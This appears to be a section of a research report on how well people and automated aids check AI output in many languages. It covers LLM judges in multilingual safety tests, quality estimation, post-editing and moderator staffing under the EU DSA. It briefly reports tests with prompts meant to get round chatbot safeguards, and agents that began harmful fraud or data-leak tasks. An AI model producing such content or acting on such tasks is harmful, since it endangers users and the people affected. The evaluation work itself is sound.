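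When an answer opened confidently, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure averages the French, German and Japanese speakers, so it isn't the right baseline for any one group. Rathi and colleagues found that French speakers relied on French answers about as much as on English ones, German speakers relied somewhat less on German answers than on English ones, and Japanese speakers relied more on Japanese answers. Japanese speakers also relied more on hesitant answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because polite Japanese is full of hedges and people learn to ignore them.

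To estimate how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer, the researchers multiplied these reliance rates by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong in a separate exam. The estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the reliance rates may not be.

These results suggest that the same person may check less in one language than in another, but they don't measure how often people detect errors, because participants never saw the answers. Rathi and colleagues studied only high-resource languages and note that reliance may differ in low-resource ones. A Yoruba speaker who has often seen chatbots write bad Yoruba might check everything, while one with no Yoruba reference works to consult might see no point in checking.

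### An experiment that would compare languages

A fair comparison needs the same planted errors in every language, as in QE4PE, but in languages ranging from, say, German to Maasai. Researchers would start with careful human translations of one set of English texts, to keep other errors to a minimum. They would then plant several kinds of error: a swapped number, a lost "except", a wrong medical term, a broken word ending. Speakers from different regions would approve the answer key, and the researchers would discard any error that some speakers considered an acceptable variant. A separate test could cover dialect errors, with written instructions about which variety to expect.

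Some passages would contain no planted errors, to measure false alarms, and timing the reviewers would show whether high detection simply reflects slow reading. Bilingual reviewers could check half of the texts in each of two languages, as in the reliance study, to separate a person's general skill at finding errors from the effect of the language. A second round with real model output would show how the natural mix of errors changes the result.

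QE4PE's three editors per language and condition would be far too few to compare detection rates between languages. If individual reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is a guess, then 20 reviewers per language would give each language's average a standard error of 3.4 points, and the difference between two languages with separate reviewers a standard error of 4.7 points. A 15-point gap would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a 5-point gap would not. Twenty qualified reviewers are easy to find for German, but WMT had four for Maasai.

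## Automatic checks and English translations as aids to reviewers

Software that took over part of the checking would be welcome when there are only four annotators, as there were for Maasai. An organisation can have a language model grade the output, use a program to pick out the items that most need human review, or translate everything into English for English-speaking reviewers. These aids are fairly good at ranking AI systems and, with some human help, at estimating how much of the output is bad. They are much less reliable at finding individual errors, and in several studies they did worst in low-resource languages.

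### How each aid works

An LLM judge receives written criteria, a piece of AI output and usually the question that prompted it. It returns a score, a choice between two answers or a label such as "acceptable". Once someone has written the criteria and tried them on a few examples, the judge can evaluate thousands of items. The organisation may have a person review the items the judge rejects, or simply report the judge's totals.

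Quality estimation software reads a source sentence and its translation and predicts how good the translation is, without a correct version to compare it with. The organisation chooses a cut-off score, publishes the translations above it and sends the rest to a reviewer. This saves reviewers the time of reading the higher-scoring translations, but any errors in those translations stay in the published text.

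In review through English, an English speaker reads a machine translation of the output and decides whether the original is acceptable. This makes reviewers easy to find, but they are checking two systems at once, because the translation may introduce faults or hide those in the original.

### One LLM judge in ten languages

The joint test in which the Canadian team had to repair Cantonese translations also tested an LLM judge. In early 2025, Vij and colleagues gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language, which required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A third model and human annotators each judged whether the answers were acceptable and whether they were refusals.

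| Language | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The rate at which the judge and the annotators disagreed doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. It was at least three times as high in Japanese as in Kiswahili, although Japanese has far more text. Several things besides the judge's command of the language affected these rates, so we can't conclude from them that it understood Kiswahili better.

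Prompts that tried to get round safeguards caused the most disagreement in every language other than English where teams used them. The Cantonese and Farsi teams left these prompts out and worked with 148 and 248 prompts respectively. The low disagreement rate in Cantonese may therefore reflect an easier test. Even so, the Cantonese annotator was quite critical of the judge, which accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they gave no detailed steps.

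The judge was also often reading answers in English. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the answers in one of the Japanese tests were in English. The Telugu rate is therefore weaker evidence of how well the judge assesses Telugu than it appears.

Politeness also affected how well the judge recognised refusals. Chatbots tend to refuse indirectly in Japanese, Korean, Farsi and French, where a flat "no" can seem rude. In Farsi, the judge recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. In Japanese, it recognised 67 of the 152 refusals that annotators found for one of the models. The French team reports 3% disagreement about whether answers were acceptable and 8% about whether they were refusals, so disagreement over refusals may account for part of the rates in the table. This matters less to an organisation that only wants to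 know whether an answer is harmful.

The human verdicts are uncertain too. One person annotated all the Farsi answers, and another all the Telugu ones. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Each published rate also comes from a single run of the test. The Japanese team adds that annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which probably made them agree with the judge more often.

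### What a low discrepancy rate can hide

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model. They leave out the attempts to get round safeguards.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that annotators found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Discrepancy rate on acceptability | 10% | 4.75% |
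| Judge's detection rate | 51% | 37% |

The judge accepted 19 of Model 2's 30 unacceptable answers, even though its discrepancy rate was below 5%. A judge that accepted every answer from Model 2 would have had a discrepancy rate of only 7.5%.

Across the languages, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. For example, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test.

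In Japanese, the annotators agreed with all 52 of the judge's rejections. If this pattern held, an organisation could block rejected answers without human review and have its reviewers read the accepted ones, which is the opposite of the usual arrangement. It might not hold, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have gone along with them. In Kiswahili, the judge rejected some answers that people found acceptable.

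### Judging what agents do

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise that tested two AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The tests covered fraud and the leaking of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two LLM judges and human annotators assessed both the agents' actions and the results. Depending on the language, the discrepancy rate ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the averages at about 23% and 28% and concludes that LLM judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

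In the chatbot exercise, the average over the ten languages was between 7% and 9%. Agents are harder to judge because a judge has to follow a series of actions. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification. Annotators failed them for starting, while some of the judges passed them because they hadn't finished. But this time the organisers also hid the judges' verdicts from the annotators, so part of the increase may be because the earlier rates were too low.

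The rates came closer to following resource level this time, with the highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is still weak evidence, because a rate of 25% measured on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, each agent attempted the tasks only once per language, and faulty translations of the tools caused some of the failures. Both judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so making them stricter everywhere would have made the Mandarin results worse.

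### How well researchers have validated LLM judges

Most researchers who use LLM judges work in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. In 23 of the 33, the researchers compared the judge with human verdicts or an established answer key. They did so as follows:

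| Languages in which researchers validated the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| All the languages they used it in | 15 |
| Some of them | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Not specified | 3 |
| None | 10 |

Fewer than half of the papers therefore offer evidence that the judge worked in every language where the researchers relied on it. In one of the ten papers without any such comparison, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali text. The researchers justified this by citing earlier work on how well such models handle many languages.

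The survey also collects results from papers that did compare judges with people. Watts and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers in ten Indian languages. They measured its agreement with people using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two raters. Kappa averaged 0.49 when GPT-4 chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored a single answer, with Bengali and Odia particularly low. GPT-4 was better at ranking whole models. The rank correlation between its ranking and the one based on human verdicts was 0.76, presumably because many of its mistakes on single answers cancelled out.

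A model's agreement with expert reviewers can depend more on the task than on the language. Dinh and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.95 with expert graders when models marked science exam answers in English and German. When models rated summaries of court decisions in German, French and Italian, Rolshoven and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.26 with lawyers' ratings, falling to 0.07 on subjective qualities such as clarity. All four languages in these studies are well resourced.

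Judges are also inconsistent between languages. Fu and Liu (2025) had several models judge the same content in 25 languages. Their verdicts agreed across languages with a kappa of only about 0.3, and agreement was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger judges were not reliably more consistent.

These papers mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has found similar problems. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares scores from LLM judges with those from native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, the last too low to distinguish from chance. The judges also avoided extreme scores. Native speakers' average scores for the different models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged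 only from 1.89 to 2.89. Researchers therefore could not infer much from a judge's middling score about whether a Bashkir reader would find the text good or very bad.

LLM judges can also be biased. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that they favour machine translations over human-written text, even when the translation gets the meaning wrong. The bias is stronger in low-resource languages. If such a judge compared a draft with a reviewer's correction, it might well choose the draft.

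### Sending only doubtful translations to a person

Quality estimation has to find the sentences that need editing. Wijesiri and colleagues tested this on their Sinhala literary texts, which Google Translate had drafted and professionals had edited. They measured the probability that the software ranks a sentence that needed editing as worse than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A model they trained on this kind of text scored 0.745. COMET-QE, a ready-made quality estimator, scored 0.58, and a simple comparison of meaning between source and translation scored 0.45.

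A score of 0.745 would save reviewers only a modest amount of work. If the quality scores of the good and the bad sentences each followed a bell curve of the same width, the organisation would have to send the reviewer 64% of the good sentences to catch 90% of those that need editing. If half of all sentences needed editing, the reviewer would still read 77% of the text, and a tenth of the faulty sentences would go out unread.

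This may underrate the software, because around half of the edits in these texts were purely stylistic, and a quality score can't predict which acceptable sentences an editor will choose to polish. The software might do better at finding real errors. But results in other languages are also modest. According to the survey of LLM judges, Sato and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to estimate the quality of translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The correlation with human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.52.

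Some failures are worse than these averages suggest. A film transcript that came back in Russian instead of Kazakh did not get a low score, so an organisation that sent only low-scoring documents to a person would have published it.

### Having a model make the corrections

Besides flagging bad sentences, software can try to fix them, a task called automatic post-editing. Wijesiri and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on drafts and the professionals' corrected versions. They measured the edit rate between the model's output and the human correction, where a lower rate means less work remains. In a second version, they penalised the model for departing from the draft.

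| Text | Unedited draft | After the model's edits | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala literature (Google Translate) | 25.0% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Tamil news (Google Translate) | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.7% |
| Marathi, from a WMT contest | 22.9% | 22.2% | 21.7% |
| Sinhala web text (NLLB-1.3B) | 59.2% | 56.9% | 55.2% |

The model made the drafts of Sinhala literature and Tamil news slightly worse. For the literature, no penalty strength did better than leaving the draft unchanged. The model improved the poor drafts of Sinhala web text, but they were still at 55%, well above the 30% to 40% at which the Spanish translators stopped saving time.

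GPT-5.2, a much larger model, did no better. It had to decide whether each literary sentence needed editing before changing anything, and its output differed from the human version by 37%. The edit rate somewhat overstates the model's errors because it also counts good rewordings as differences, but the model still rewrote much more than the professionals thought necessary.

Automatic correction would be more useful if the model's probabilities showed which edits were likely to be right, because a person could then check only the doubtful ones. In the literary texts, however, Gemma gave the words in its useful edits an average probability of 0.81 and those in its needless edits 0.80. Across the three kinds of Sinhala text that the team analysed in this way, the model made two to five needless edits for every useful one. A reviewer would have to check every edit and then look for the errors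 the model had left uncorrected.

### Judging a text through English

A leaked Facebook document from 2022 describes how the company ran borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking moderators could decide on them. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath (2025) showed four Mandarin posts from the document to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, and the translations to people in the United States. They asked both groups whether the posts broke rules such as those on hate speech and violent content. After removing careless respondents, they had 88 Mandarin speakers and 175 English speakers.

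The translations were very poor. A post that meant "You go die" was translated as "Monkey", and one that called someone a devious woman became "thief". Mandarin speakers were more likely than English speakers to object to three of the four posts. English speakers objected more to the fourth, a remark about a person's "dead" fans that was translated as "Die loyal fans". The differences were statistically significant for three of the posts, including the fourth. Moderators who relied on the English would thus have been too lenient on some posts and too strict on another.

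Four short, slangy posts are a tiny sample, and the translations are several years old. The two groups also lived in different countries and may have had different standards. Lien and Vishwanath wrote accurate English versions but did not show them to anyone. A third group reading those would have shown how much of the difference came from the translation.

Better translation would still not show reviewers grammatical errors in the original text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen", which has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand. It and the correct version both translate as "We were supposed to go to Thailand". An English-speaking moderator looking for threats doesn't need to notice the error, but a publisher of Finnish schoolbooks does.

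LLM judges don't reliably fill this gap. Three of the five models the team used to select test sentences accepted the faulty Finnish. On the finished test, which covers 30 languages, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). That corresponds to judging roughly two thirds of the sentences correctly, compared with half by guessing. The linguists kept the sentences that fooled models most often, so the result exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary text. When models failed, they usually accepted a faulty sentence, which is more harmful in a reviewer's assistant than rejecting a good one.

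English works much better for checking whether meaning survives. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small LLM judges compared the results with the originals. On 300 of these round trips, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators, and agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for others. The judges only had to read English, so their weakness in languages such as Kinyarwanda didn't matter.

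Translating a text back into English and comparing it with the original finds lost meaning with little effort, and would probably catch a dropped "except". It can miss an error if a model makes the same mistake in both directions. A model that always uses the wrong Kinyarwanda word for "kidney" may turn that word back into "kidney", and the English will look perfect. The method also needs an English original, so it can be used on a translated leaflet but not on a chatbot's answer to a question in Kinyarwanda.

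### Checking the judge takes reviewers

An organisation can't tell whether an automatic judge works in a language until people who know the language have labelled some of the same items, and it was already short of those people. The shortage also limits the evidence. None of the 33 papers in the survey covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages they cover are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

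To estimate a judge's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, an organisation needs roughly 100 answers that are actually bad. If one answer in ten is bad, people must label about 1,000 to find that many. Participants in the Chinese rewriting experiment took four minutes to correct each chatbot answer. At that rate, the labelling would take 67 hours, or about 17 hours for each of four Maasai annotators. The time would double if two people labelled every answer to guard against one person's mistakes.

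Labelling 1,000 answers to test an automatic judge is worthwhile if the judge then handles 100,000 answers, which would take people nearly 6,700 hours. It is hard to justify if the organisation has only 2,000 answers to check, because labelling half of them leaves little work to save. This will often be the case for smaller languages.

### Why the aids may still be worth using

An imperfect judge looks better when the alternative is no check at all, and people also miss many errors. The professional editors in QE4PE corrected 44% of the planted errors, while the Japanese judge caught 51% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% from the other. These are different tasks, so the figures don't show that the judge is as good as an editor, but it would be unfair to compare it with a reviewer who catches everything.

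Judges can also improve. According to the survey, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model to judge answers in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and such specialised judges typically beat much larger general ones. The strongest 2026 models score nearly as well on exams in Swahili and Yoruba as in English, so a judge built on one of them may well do better than the judges in these studies. Nobody seems to have tested this with enough native speakers to be sure.

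The best argument for judges is that people can correct their totals by labelling a small sample. The calculation needs two shares from the sample, the share of rejected items that are really bad and the share of accepted items that are really bad:

bad items = (rejected × share of rejected that are bad) + (accepted × share of accepted that are bad)

The Japanese counts for Model 1 provide both shares. All 41 answers the judge rejected were unacceptable, and so were 40 of the 359 it accepted, or 11.1%. Suppose the judge then assesses another 10,000 answers from the same model to the same kind of prompt, and rejects 1,000. The corrected estimate of unacceptable answers is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.111, or about 2,000, twice the number rejected. The margin of error is roughly 300 either way. If people had labelled only 100 of the accepted answers, the margin would be about 550, and the labelling would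 take less than seven hours at four minutes per answer.

So the judge doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its mistakes are stable and someone has measured them. That condition can easily fail. In the same data, 4.9% of the answers the judge accepted from Model 2 were unacceptable (19 of 389), compared with 11.1% for Model 1. Anyone who applied Model 1's rate to Model 2 would estimate 54 unacceptable answers in total, when the annotators found 30. Only the chatbot had changed, while the judge, language and prompts stayed the same. An organisation therefore needs a fresh sample whenever it changes its model, and probably whenever it adds a language.

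The correction also applies only to the total. In the example, about 1,000 unacceptable answers remain among the 9,000 that the judge accepted, and nothing indicates which ones they are. The total is enough for a safety institute that wants to compare two chatbots, but a hospital that sends the answers to patients has to find the bad ones, and reading all 9,000 would take a fluent reviewer 600 hours.

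## Who does the checking and how many reviewers each language has

Many languages have very few reviewers, but not always because few people could do the work. Social media companies report only a handful of moderators for some languages and none for others. Tamil and Kiswahili each have about 80 million speakers, so any shortage of moderators for them probably comes from how companies hire. For a language like Greenlandic, which has fewer than 60,000 speakers, the number of qualified people also limits how many reviewers there can be. The evidence therefore supports the third premise more strongly in its claim that fewer people are available to do the checking than in its claim that fewer are able to.

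The best-documented reviewers are content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Most of the posts they read come from people, but software does most of the sorting and leaves the doubtful cases to moderators, so part of their job is to check an AI system's decisions. Nobody seems to publish comparable counts by language for people who check chatbot answers, so conclusions about them are based on the moderation figures.

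### Load per reviewer

The number of reviewers means little without the amount of work they share:

load per reviewer = items per day × minutes per item ÷ number of reviewers

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Items per day | Minutes per item | Reviewers | Minutes of work per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 100,000 | 1 | 250 | 400 |
| Small language | 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 667 |
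| Small language, slower checking | 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 1,333 |

An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so the reviewers for the large language can keep up. The small language has only 2% as much text, but each of its three reviewers would have to work 11 hours a day to check it all. If every item takes twice as long, perhaps because there are no good dictionaries, they can check only 36% of the items in a normal working day.

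With five reviewers, the small language would have the same load per reviewer as the large one if both teams checked at the same speed. Team size also determines whether someone is always on duty. A week has 168 hours, so covering all of them takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A language with three reviewers has nobody on duty for part of every week, even if its total load is light.

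### What platforms must report in the European Union

Most of the current figures exist because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Its Article 42, quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and training. These platforms must publish a report at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

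*Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by a Danish government body called the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, compares the reports that eight platforms released in April 2024. The table gives the number of moderators for some of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram share moderators.

| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | LinkedIn | X |
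|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 2,334 | 17,507 | 1,148 | 1,152 | 1,570 |
| German | 223 | 837 | 352 | 73 | 23 | 61 |
| Italian | 164 | 439 | 229 | 14 | 23 | 1 |
| Polish | 66 | 201 | 353 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 20 | 43 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 6 | 27 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official languages covered | 24 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

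A small language can have as many moderators per speaker as a large one. Facebook and Instagram had 223 moderators for German and three for Estonian. That is 74 times as many for German, which has roughly 80 times as many speakers, so Estonian had slightly more moderators per speaker. But three moderators were too few to keep someone on duty around the clock.

The number of users per moderator can vary more between companies than between languages. In Denmark, TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for about 52,000 users, and Facebook had one for about 733,000, a fourteenfold difference. Across Danish, Swedish and Finnish, the number varied less than twofold on TikTok and a little over fourfold on Facebook.

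These counts are hard to compare because some platforms count a moderator who speaks three languages three times, and because the way a platform counts can change from one report to the next. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, gives Meta's February 2025 figures for Facebook and Instagram in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. Meta listed 3,110 moderators for Spanish, up from 147 less than a year earlier, and 2,088 for Portuguese, up from 45. Meta is unlikely to have hired 5,000 people for these two languages in that time, and had presumably started to include staff who review Latin American posts.

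YouTube's figure for English, by contrast, fell by three quarters, from 17,507 to 4,187. The later report adds a category of 5,747 "agnostic" moderators, who review material that requires no language, such as images. YouTube had probably counted many of them under English before, so the fall probably overstates any cut in English-speaking moderators.

### Moderators relative to the number of posts

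The number of users is only a rough guide to workload, since some users post far more than others. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) instead compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. It covers six companies and uses reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. It estimates the amount of content on X from a complete day of tweets, and on YouTube from a random sample of about 26,000 videos.

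The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million EU users of X, or 14% of the total, had no moderator for their national language, as did 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%). Some of what these people post is still moderated, because many of them also write in English or another large language. In countries where X had no moderator for an official language, that language made up 31% of tweets on average.

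Among the languages that had moderators, X had 27 for every million daily posts in English, 9% of that rate in Portuguese, and 7% (about 1.9 per million) in Arabic and Spanish. That is about 37,000 posts a day for each English moderator and 530,000 for each Arabic or Spanish one. At 100 posts an hour, a moderator could read 800 in a working day, or only about 2% of those English posts and 0.15% of the Arabic or Spanish ones.

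The estimate for Spanish and Portuguese may be too low. Article 42 covers moderation "in respect of the service offered in the Union", but the tweets came from all over the world, and most Spanish and Portuguese speakers live in Latin America. If X left out the people who moderate Mexican or Brazilian posts, it had more moderators for these languages than the comparison assumes. The jump in Meta's figures suggests leaving them out could make a very large difference.

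Languages with fewer posts don't always have fewer moderators per post. X had a single moderator for Bulgarian and about the same number for Italian, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. Only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English. Bulgarian's high ratio is little evidence of X's commitment to the language, since one moderator is enough to make a language with few posts look well staffed.

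X's first report, which *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) summarises, listed at most two moderators each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. The April 2024 figures listed none for any of the four languages.

(The Media Leader gives the volume of Bulgarian posts as 92,000 a day. One moderator for 92,000 posts would be about 11 per million, which is fewer than in English, so either that number or the ranking must be wrong. A volume of 9,200 would fit.)

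For most of the languages it covered, YouTube had more moderators per unit of content than it had for English, with Spanish and Portuguese among the exceptions. Its moderator rate across Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of its English rate, compared with 7.5% at X. The researchers suggest several reasons why companies differ, including a policy of having at least one moderator per language, different amounts of harmful content, pressure from regulators, advertising revenue and wages.

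The languages that did worst were very large languages spoken mostly outside Europe, and small European languages on the smaller platforms. Low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Tamil are missing from the comparison. They aren't official EU languages, so platforms don't have to report on them, and most don't.

### How many moderators would be enough

English may have too few moderators itself, so comparing other languages with it can't show whether any language has enough. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated how many moderators Twitter (now X) would need to deal with hate speech. They took all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label samples in eight large languages. They then used the labels to simulate a system in which software ranks posts and moderators read them from the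 top. The ranking combined how hateful a post seemed with how much attention it had attracted in its first ten minutes.

The number of posts that moderators can review follows from a formula much like the one for load:

posts reviewed per day = moderators × posts per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per post

Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each moderator reviews 100 posts an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators review every post independently because people often disagree about what counts as hateful. That works out to 267 fully reviewed posts a day per moderator. They also assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. On those assumptions, the 25 Spanish-speaking moderators that X reported in April 2024 could have reviewed about 2,100 of the more than ten million posts a day.

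Having software rank tweets for review helps a small number of moderators find more hate speech. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that the software scored highest. Even so, the moderators that X reported in 2023 would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. They would have reduced exposure substantially in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

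Preventing most of the exposure to hate speech took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, mainly because there were more than nine times as many Arabic posts to review. Arabic accounted for 6.6% of original tweets and German for 0.7%. The software was also somewhat worse at ranking hate speech in Arabic, so more harmless posts reached the top of the moderators' list.

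Cost rises less steeply than the number of moderators because wages differ across languages. Tonneau and colleagues assumed $4.53 an hour for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt, and $15.15 for German. At those rates, 10,000 Arabic-speaking moderators would cost about $132 million a year, three times the roughly $44 million for 1,000 German-speaking moderators. X has not filled the gap, even though low wages make it cheaper to do so.

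Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. For German, the cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech was about $21 million, less than half of the highest fine under the German law of the time. Their argument is weaker for all eight languages together, because the cost was 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. That is a lot for any company, and it covers only the moderators' wages.

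The estimates depend heavily on speed. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators on the main assumptions, but only 3,611 if one person checked each post and read 200 an hour. The simulation uses the same reading speed for every language. If posts in one language take twice as long to judge, for example because they mix dialects or vary in spelling, that language needs twice as many moderators for the same result.

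The number of moderators shows how much checking a platform could do, but the platform may actually do much less. Five months after the tweets appeared, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The removal rate did not differ detectably between languages, even though German had relatively many moderators and a law that required removal. However, the samples were too small to reveal modest differences, and the staffing figures date from a year after the tweets, when the company had a new owner.

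### The reports of 2026

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their DSA reports. The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents them as easier to compare. For languages, the improvement is limited. The law requires platforms to state how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that only four of the eight largest social media platforms did so:

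| Platform | Accuracy figures by language |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | by country instead |
| Pinterest | none |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used countries instead. Country figures work acceptably for Hungary, but a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and one for Finland combines Finnish and Swedish.

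Accuracy is also of little use to a reviewer. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall (detection rate) of 52%. Like the LLM judge's low discrepancy rate in Japanese, the high accuracy mostly reflects how few posts break the rules. YouTube's software had an accuracy of 98.9% on users' content and a recall of 0.15%. It isn't clear what YouTube counted to get such a low recall. But if a platform's software finds few violations in a language, users and moderators have to find the rest.

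TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The number of users rose by 9 million in the same six months.

In earlier TikTok reports, the smallest languages did not suffer most from such cuts. Between the reports of April and December 2024, the number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 to 15 and the number of Dutch-speaking ones from 162 to 99, while the number of Estonian-speaking ones rose from 7 to 17. TikTok may have wanted a minimum team for each language or changed how it counted moderators.

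The quality of the reports is still in dispute. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a meeting on 2 December 2026 where officials and platforms discussed inconsistencies in the data. The platforms promised to publish the most accurate figures they could.

### Large languages with few moderators

Outside Europe, the evidence comes mostly from interviews and surveys. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, covers four languages. They are Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia (about 100 million speakers); Kiswahili and Tamil (about 80 million each); and Quechua, a family of indigenous languages of the Andes (about 10 million). The researchers surveyed 562 frequent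 social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff and campaigners.

Companies often give moderators from one country posts from the whole region, including dialects they don't speak well, which leads to many mistakes. The number of Arabic moderators can therefore be misleading. If most of them come from one country, few may be able to reliably judge posts from another, such as Tunisia. The number of English moderators can also be misleading, because companies assign posts from around the world to moderators who have a basic command of English.

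Elswah and colleagues describe moderators in all four languages as overworked and underpaid. The moderators read disturbing posts for long hours, with few breaks and little psychological support. This is bad for them and may also lower the detection rate, since tired people presumably miss more, though the interviews can't show by how much.

Many posts in Quechua go unchecked. Some users told researchers that they write in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often don't moderate it. This gives them more freedom, but it also lets people post threats and abuse. Quechua speakers also complained that platforms wrongly removed their posts, so some moderation does happen.

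JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts in their own native language, and users seem happy with the results. Elswah and colleagues doubt whether a much larger platform could do the same. The approach also requires moderators from every region.

People who can do this work exist, however. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists for *Think Outside the Data*, all of whom build language tools or detect harmful content in the same four languages. One who had worked at Meta said that its safety team put the United States first because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. Small firms said that big technology companies were often interested in their tools and data, but only if they were free. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said the company had proposed volunteer work.

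These views come from people with reason to want more investment, and only three of them specialised in Quechua. Companies might answer that local firms' tools weren't good enough, or that a Quechua moderator would have little to do. Neither answer explains why Kiswahili or Tamil lacks moderators. These languages have many potential reviewers, and a company that wanted more could probably hire them within months.

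### Translators, annotators and volunteers

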